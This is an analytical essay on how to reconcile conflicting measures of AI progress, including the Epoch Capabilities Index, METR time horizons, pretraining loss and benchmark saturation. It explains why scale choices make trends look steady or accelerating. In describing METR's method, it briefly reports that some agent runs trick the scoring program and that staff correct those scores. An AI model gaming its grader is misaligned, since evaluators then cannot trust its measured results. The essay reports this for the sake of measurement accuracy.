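# Reconciling conflicting indicators of how fast AI capabilities are advancing

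## What does it mean to say that AI is advancing fast?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by scoring models on standard tests, measuring how long human experts need for tasks that models can finish, estimating the computing power used in training, checking how well models predict text, polling forecasters, and looking for signs of AI in revenue and productivity statistics. In late 2026, these indicators imply different rates of improvement.

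Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number per model, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Yet in large surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outdo human workers at every task has tended to fall around the middle of the century.

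All three can be true at once. The ECI figure is in points on a constructed scale, the OpenAI figure is an error rate on a sample of the company's own code, and the survey figure is a calendar year. "Fast" means little unless the speaker specifies what is changing, in what unit, and compared with when. People who argue about the pace of AI have often made different assumptions about these without noticing.

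### How developers make a model

Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. This loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

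*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this stage as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes out of this stage.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. RL works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check whether the model succeeded, for instance by running a program's tests. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Rob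 Wiblin gives this as a main reason models are so much better at coding than at most other work.

Developers train a reasoning model to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The term covers more than one change. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing when answering, and the written-out reasoning itself all arrived within the same few months. This makes it hard to attribute a jump in scores after that date to any one of them.

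Pretraining loss doesn't measure the second stage, so a developer can improve its RL for years while the loss hardly changes. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's record from 2023 to late 2025 this way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of AI is how capable models are at a given date. The rate is how much the level changes in a year, and acceleration is a change in the rate. A trend break is a date at which the best-fitting rate changes.

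News reports tend to confuse the level of AI capabilities with their rate of improvement, and that rate with acceleration. A record score shows that the level has risen, which is expected even if the rate hasn't changed. A score that climbs 14 points every year is not accelerating, however impressive each new model looks. With exponential growth, the answer depends on the measure. Something that doubles every six months gains more in each half-year than in the one before, so it curves upward on a linear axis, but its doubling time is constant, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Two people can therefore look at the same numbers and disagree about whether they show acceleration without either being wrong.

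The apparent pace also depends on which models are measured. Most trend lines follow frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and the typical release is well below them. On the same day in August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150, and the small, cheap GPT-5 nano, which has 141. An average over all releases would change with the number of small models companies released that month, which is a good reason not to use one. But because the frontier is a maximum, a single company can change the whole trend. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the frontier's speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up until late 2025. If so, the claim that AI sped up in 2024 holds for the frontier but not for Anthropic, one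 of the two companies that now lead it.

A claim that AI is advancing fast may also refer to what models can do, what people do with them, or the effects of that use. A test score only samples what a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of the ECI. Use also depends on price, habit and trust, and it can jump while capability keeps to its trend. Wiblin gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025 but compared them to a powerful alien tool two months later. Over the same period, the ECI kept rising at about the same rate as it had since 2024. Most likely, steady improvement had made delegating a task to the agents faster than doing it oneself. The effects of AI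 on output per worker or employment come later still, after firms have reorganised around it.

### What each indicator counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. An index such as the ECI combines many benchmarks into one score, measured in points. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR builds the METR Capability Index (MCI) from its own tasks.

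Time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task a model can handle, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

Training compute, an input to AI progress, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability, and researchers usually state its growth as a factor per year. Because both grow at the same time, their effects are hard for outsiders to separate. In 2024 Epoch AI tried to do so by comparing the log-perplexity of 231 language models with their dates and training compute.

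Pretraining loss also has a definite unit, the average negative logarithm of a probability. But two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same test text and split it into tokens the same way.

Uplift studies measure how much faster or better people work with AI than without it, usually as a percentage. Economic data cover adoption (the share of people or firms that use AI), productivity (output per hour) and revenue. AI companies often quote revenue as a run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

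Expert surveys record opinions about the future, expressed as a year or a probability. The answers depend heavily on how the question defines the milestone.

### One steady advance on two tests

Suppose for a moment that a model's ability really were a single number, θ, and that every test had a difficulty b on the same scale. A common assumption in the theory of testing is that the expected score p then follows a logistic curve:

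p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The curve is steep around that point and flattens out on either side, near zero when ability is far below difficulty and near 100% when it is far above. In a hypothetical case, ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and each year's models take an easy test and a hard one.

| Year | Ability θ | Easy test (b = 0) | Hard test (b = 4) |
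|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 27% |

Ability rose by the same amount every year, but the yearly gains shrank on the easy test (23, 15 and 7 points) and grew on the hard test (3, 7 and 15 points). A commentator looking only at the easy test could write that AI progress is stalling, while one looking only at the hard test could write that it is accelerating. Gains on the easy test shrank because scores were nearing the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Gains on the hard test grew because AI was only beginning to be able to answer its questions.

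Anyone who knows the curve can recover the steady advance from the scores. On both tests, the odds of success, p/(1−p), multiply by e (about 2.7) every year, so the logarithm of the odds rises by exactly one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to combine many benchmarks into one scale, and the ECI is based on its method. The paper's formula also gives each benchmark a slope. The curve is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them within a small range of ability. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a gentler curve.

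### Why capability has no natural scale

This solves the problem of saturation and improves on raw percentages, but it leaves a harder problem. Saying that AI improved more this year than last means comparing two gains on the scale, which only makes sense if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of capability.

The same trend can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. One step in earthquake magnitude corresponds to about 32 times the energy, so a series of quakes that rises evenly in magnitude rises exponentially in energy. Seismologists know what both scales measure and can convert one into the other. AI test scores have no agreed underlying quantity like energy, so researchers can't check whether equal increases in score are equal increases in capability.

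Part of the arbitrariness is harmless. Changing a scale's zero and unit multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, so a straight trend line stays straight. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit of their scale by giving WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

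Other changes of scale turn the straight line into a curve. If we replace θ in the example above with φ = e^θ, and b with B = e^b, the formula becomes p = φ/(φ + B). Ability over the same four years is now 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the yearly gain grows from 1.7 to 12.7, so the steady advance has become exponential. Both scales predict exactly the same scores on every test, so no test result can distinguish between them.

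Two of the best-known graphs in the field differ in a very similar way. The ECI rises linearly and METR's time horizon rises exponentially, but to a good approximation they show the same trend on different scales, so the difference in shape is no reason to find one more alarming than the other. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score C predicts time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85) through the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). By that formula, the frontier's yearly gain at the time, 0.55 units, multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

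An axis in hours of work at least has a familiar unit, but treating capability as proportional to time horizon gives implausible results. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, so that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem, but then we are choosing the scale by our sense of what is plausible, which the measurement was supposed to improve on.

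In the notes accompanying its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It acknowledges that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. The claim of linearity depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, with only the position and slope varying. Under that assumption, the data determine the relative sizes of the gaps between models. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that keeps that order fits equally well. Real benchmarks are only roughly logistic, so the straight ECI trend is weaker evidence of steady progress than it appears.

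Loss and revenue have units that weren't invented for AI, but both are hard to translate into capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Revenue measures what customers will pay for, which matters a great deal but reflects how AI is used rather than what it can do.

### What survives without one

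Stretching a capability scale changes the gaps between models but not their order, so it doesn't affect rankings. But noise can make rankings uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, a range that includes several rivals' scores. Rankings can also depend on how much weight each subject gets. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering.

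Stretching the ability scale doesn't change dates either. In the example, models first pass 50% on the hard test in year 4 however the scale is drawn. Gaps between models also stay the same when they are measured in time. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For many practical purposes, this lag is also more useful than a gap in index points, because a defender wants to know how many months there are to prepare.

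Changes of pace within one scale depend only partly on how its axis is stretched. A smooth stretch multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sharp bend by the same factor, so the date of the bend and the ratio of the two slopes stay the same. Comparisons over several years are less reliable, since the stretch may differ from one end of the line to the other. A bend can also come from a change in the tests behind the scale. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems appeared at about the time of the first reasoning models. If they separate models more finely than the old ones in ways the fitted curves miss, an index can bend even though the pace of improvement in ability did not change.

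We can therefore be more confident that a speed-up happened than about how large it was. For the one in 2024, Epoch AI estimated a 90% acceleration on the ECI starting in April and a 40% acceleration on METR's time horizon starting in October. Both series show a change that year, but the estimates of its size differ by about a factor of two. Speed-ups are even harder to compare when one is measured in loss and the other in capability. Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that capability rises seven times faster, and nobody yet knows how to convert one rate into the other.

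## How fast are benchmark scores rising?

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so few can show several years of progress. Some recent ones have saturated faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. In January 2026, all models combined had solved only 17 of its 48 private questions (Epoch AI, 2026). Less than eight months later, a single model scored 98%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the two benchmarks can now measure little or no further improvement.

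In January, models were closer to the highest achievable score on FrontierMath than their scores suggested. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the original version of Tier 4 had an error rate of 40%. If the errors were spread evenly, a perfect mathematician would have been marked correct on only about 29 of the 48 private questions, and models had already solved nearly 60% of those.

Researchers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced one in November that covers chip design, biology, law and other well-paid fields, and the best model scores 12%. But a new test has no earlier scores, so it can't show whether progress was faster in 2026 than in 2024. That comparison requires linking old tests to new ones.

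### Joining the tests

The ECI does this with the logistic curve from the example of the easy and hard tests, plus a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C−D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. All three are unknown at the start. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores at once. The fit uses no release dates, company names or compute figures, so nothing in the method forces newer models to come out ahead.

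Some benchmarks saturate sooner than others because they have steeper slopes, meaning that scores rise faster with each ECI point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write code for odd machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 extra ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Both times are close to Epoch's range of one to three years.

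An old model and a recent one that were never given the same test can be compared through a model that shares a test with each. Suppose the old model scored 50% on an easy test. A later model scored 95% on that test and 12% on a hard one, and the recent model scored 73% on the hard one. With both slopes set to 1, the logarithms of the odds put the later model 2.9 units above the old one and the recent model another 3.0 units up, so the recent model is 5.9 units above the old one. The ECI has many such links because, as of September 2026, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, from WinoGrande to the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4. But when a score is near 0% or 100%, a small change in it can change the estimated distance a lot. If the later model had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, the distance would have grown by half a unit.

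Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and tests with known errors so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. If a model has several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, Epoch takes the best result on each benchmark. The ECI therefore measures what a model can do at its most expensive setting. Newer models tend to have more settings, which gives them more chances at a lucky high score, though this bias is probably small.

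### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166. By November 2026 Epoch was giving the same model 169. Astra itself hadn't changed.

Small shifts like this are normal. Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change a model's score even when its own results stay the same, as its *FAQ* explains. When Epoch AI first analysed the 2024 speed-up, using models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In its data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

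The way Epoch fixes the scale can magnify the shifts at the top. It holds Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else in units of the distance between them:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Sonnet)/(C of GPT-5 − C of Sonnet)

A model at 166 is above Sonnet by 1.8 times the distance between the two anchors. If a new fit brought the anchors 8% closer together and changed nothing else, 166 would become 169. Because the anchors' scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and uncertainty about the gap between them adds to the uncertainty in all other models' scores, especially those far from both anchors.

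The most likely cause of Astra's three points is a change of method. Álvarez and Barry (2026) replaced the old fitting procedure on 4 November, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new procedure estimates a probability distribution for each model's capability, and Epoch reports the mean and a range with a 90% probability of containing the true value. The procedure also treats scores around 50% as the noisiest and scores closer to 0% or 100% as more precise.

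In the formula, a score of 100% implies infinite capability, so Epoch records it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that the results depend on this choice. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99%, and a test of a hundred questions can't distinguish the two. A model's other scores reduce this effect, so it must be much smaller than 11 points in practice. But the newest models have the most scores of 100%, so estimates at the top of the scale are the least reliable.

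### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new record when they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year. A separate line through ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6. The scores have stayed close to the reasoning line for most of two years:

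| Model | Released | ECI | Line at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 (new method) | 168 |

The last two rows are later than the data used to fit the line, so they test it as a forecast. Astra scored almost on the line. Fable 5.2 scored six points above it, at the upper edge of the 90% prediction range (164 to 174), and reached that score about five months earlier than the line predicted. A week later, Hong found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 on the index.

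Part of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend line may come from a change in scoring method. The line is based on scores from the old method, while the model's 174 comes from the new one, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score by three points even though Astra itself had not changed. If the top of the scale stretched in proportion, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the old scale. That is still above the line, but by two or three months of progress instead of five, and comfortably within the prediction range. In the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that 174 is more than the trend before Astra would have predicted. Two strong releases in one month are a reason to watch the next few, but they don't yet establish a new trend.

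### Did progress speed up in 2024?

It's easy to see a bend in a graph after the fact. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI asked which curve would have predicted the later data best, and put the question to four metrics. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2. To each it fitted eight curves, here in order from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

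| Curve | Score y at time t | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change once |
| Line with optional break | One line, or two if the data justify a break | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more gently |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
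| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

The test imitates forecasting as new models are released. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process until it had no more data. The main score was the error over the following six months, a period Epoch had chosen in advance. Epoch used this test because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict later scores badly.

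On three metrics, a separate trend for reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. The result also held when Epoch counted only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when it filled in the days between records so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

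WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch's explanation is that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like WeirdML's, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a bend even if there was one.

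The study's evidence that scores accelerated is stronger than its evidence for the shape of the acceleration. Several of the steeper curves predicted nearly as well as the two-line split on one metric or another. Epoch checked this by leaving out one data point at a time and seeing whether a different curve came first, a technique it calls approximate. The choice of curve matters to anyone extending the graph, because two lines and a hyperbola can fit the same two years about equally well, but the hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date. The split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody proposed it until 2026, when reasoning models were already well known.

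The three metrics that agreed also overlap. By September 2026 the ECI's 59 benchmarks included METR's time horizons and most of the tests in the mathematics index, so the agreement between the ECI and the other two partly reflects shared data. All three also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

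Epoch's own scores suggest that progress sped up before reasoning models appeared, although those models are the obvious explanation for the timing. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an ECI of 126.2, and nearly a year later Claude 3 Opus took the record with 126.5, a gain of 0.3 points. Non-reasoning models then gained 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Their slope of 6 points a year therefore averages a flat year and a fast one, and the fast year wasn't far below the pace of the reasoning models. This fits Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which didn't separate models by type, that the frontier went from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

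The flat year may be partly due to error in GPT-4's score, which has a 90% range of 121 to 130. If the true score was near 121, progress in 2023 was faster than it looks and the later speedup was smaller. Earlier scores don't help much, because Epoch advises caution with any from before 2023. Ordinary models seem to have begun improving faster in the spring of 2024, and reasoning models seem to have kept up that pace and raised it somewhat.

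### A different choice of tests

A single index can hide differences between subjects, as Epoch's separate subject indices show. GPT-6 Astra set a new overall record in September, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. That three-point gap equals two and a half months of progress at the usual pace. Judged by software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra did not advance the frontier.

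Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra level overall with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and below Fable 5.1, whereas Epoch's index put Astra four points above Sol, or more than three months of progress at the usual rate. Astra did improve on individual tests in the Artificial Analysis index. It scored 69% on a test of business workflows, against 60% for Sol, and on another test its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. The overall score also depends on the other tests in the index and how much each one counts, so gains like these may not raise it.

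Epoch says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Those criteria are sensible, but they don't produce a random sample of what people want from AI. A test becomes widely used partly because developers report results on it, and they report results for what they are working on. The index does include tests of other things, such as EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Mantell and Stewart reported in July 2026 that models struggled with it. But one test among 59 can't change the overall trend much, so a model that fails to learn from experience can still set records on the index.

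### Could the speed-up be an artefact?

Benchmark scores can rise without any improvement in the ability they are meant to measure. One cause is contamination, where test questions or their answers are in the training data, so a model can recall what it was supposed to work out. Developers can also train towards a test, using tasks that closely resemble it, or publish only their best results.

Any of these can inflate a score, but inflation creates a false acceleration only if it grows over time. If every model's ECI were five points too high, the trend line would shift up without changing slope. For the true pace to have stayed at 6 points a year while the index rose by 14 points a year, the inflation would have had to grow by 8 points a year, or about 17 points between September 2024 and November 2026.

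Selective reporting is unlikely to explain this. In the ECI, developer-reported scores are mostly on older tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, while nearly all scores on newer tests come from Epoch or independent leaderboards. If selective reporting inflated scores on the older tests, the early part of the graph is too high, and progress since then has been faster than the graph shows.

Contamination probably gets worse as a test ages and its questions spread online. But the leading models have saturated the oldest tests, so the top of the index depends more on newer ones, some with private questions. Epoch kept 20 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems as a separate holdout set, a useful precaution because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. If a model does much better on the other problems than on the holdout, it has probably seen them or something very like them. OpenAI also reports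 that Astra helped solve long-standing open problems, which memorization can't explain because there were no answers to leak.

Cybersecurity tests are more exposed because they rely on publicly known flaws. To address this, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench for Astra, using only flaws from June to August 2026. On the original version, Astra had scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Astra also led on a related test, ExploitGym, by 42.4% to 30.3%, so its lead doesn't depend on one set of questions, though old flaws could have helped it on both tests.

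Training towards tests is the more plausible explanation, because the timing fits. Reinforcement learning made training on tasks with checkable answers far more effective, and developers began using it heavily in the same months that the trend changed. WeirdML, the metric that showed no acceleration, is also one they had no particular reason to train for. If WeirdML were typical of skills that developers weren't focusing on, the acceleration would be confined to the skills they trained. But a single benchmark with a short history is weak evidence for that conclusion.

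Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the size of this effect. Epoch AI acknowledges that training towards benchmarks can make the ECI overestimate some models, but gives no figure. Still, inflation of 17 points should be easy to detect. Researchers could write a test in late 2026 with questions unlike anything in training, and set its difficulty using any 2024 models that are still available. With 17 points of inflation, a new model that should score 80% according to the ECI would score only about 10% if the test were as steep as ARC-AGI, and 50% if it were as shallow as WeirdML. Researchers would learn more about the true size of the speed-up from this experiment than from another year of points on the same graph.

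A smaller inflation, of a few points, could easily go unnoticed. Training towards tests can also bring real gains. A model that has practised thousands of programming problems is better at programming, which benefits its users, but its score is not evidence of equal gains in work that nobody trained it for. A rough doubling of the pace since early 2024 looks solid for mathematics and programming, but the benchmarks give much weaker evidence for the rest of what people might want from AI.

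## How fast is the length of tasks AI can complete growing?

METR's time horizon measures progress in hours of human work instead of index points. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and that the best models of late 2026 have a time horizon of about a working week. The growth rate is better established than any single model's horizon, because many of the method's errors affect old and new models alike.

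### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them, in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR then pays people to do the same tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times,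 so if one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, with software that lets it use tools. Staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

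p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%) and β is a slope. This is the same logistic curve that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The fit finds the h and β that make the model's passes and failures most probable, and it gives each task in a large family less weight so that twenty similar tasks don't dominate. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

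For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon only about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply a logistic slope (β) of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and the model should still finish 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so shallow, small errors in the measured success rate change the horizon estimate a lot. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded five percentage points more often on tasks near its 50% horizon, the estimate would have been about 40% higher.

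To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves. The method therefore doesn't build in the exponential growth found in the data.

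### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, and METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, many of which a model either always or never completes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. Every run had the same result in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running a model again on a task it has just failed is therefore less likely to work than a 50% success rate suggests.

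A horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs AI can do, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everything an employee does in a day. METR compares its experts to new hires or freelancers, who start out knowing nothing about the project, and its tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. A task also counts as long only if its steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

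Horizons also differ between kinds of work, so a reported horizon is incomplete without the tasks it was measured on. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

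The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement, even though it looks like a stricter and more practical standard. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it usually fails, because those successes flatten the curve. The result also depends on the choice of curve. The Project Euler paper considers one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a task takes a human. On that curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times METR's 80% figure for Opus 4.6.

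### From seven months to about four

METR published its first estimates in March 2025. Since 2019, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The doubling time turned out to depend heavily on where the trend line starts:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
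|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For models from before 2023, both lines use the old estimates.)

Changing the tasks shortened the two later doubling times by about a fifth, while moving the start of the trend line from 2019 to 2024 more than halved the doubling time on the new suite. We would expect this if the trend had steepened, as Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% acceleration from October 2024 also suggests. But the line from 2024 is based on the fewest models, and METR gave no margin of error for it, though it gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time from 2023.

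The new tasks steepened the trend by lowering estimates at its start and raising them at its end. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If so, the doubling times of 165 and 131 days are both correct, but for different sets of tasks.

### Running out of tasks

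Within weeks, a model had nearly exceeded what the new suite could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that in January she had expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. In February, Opus 4.6's horizon was already estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

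The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model usually fails them. The suite had few of those for Opus 4.6, so the point where its curve crossed 50% depended on results from much shorter tasks. In March, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

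Other reasonable choices also lowered the estimate. Using only the private tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on five public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Fitting alternative curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. METR had also just removed a penalty term that it had mistakenly included in the fit. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is probably why METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes in January to 293 later.

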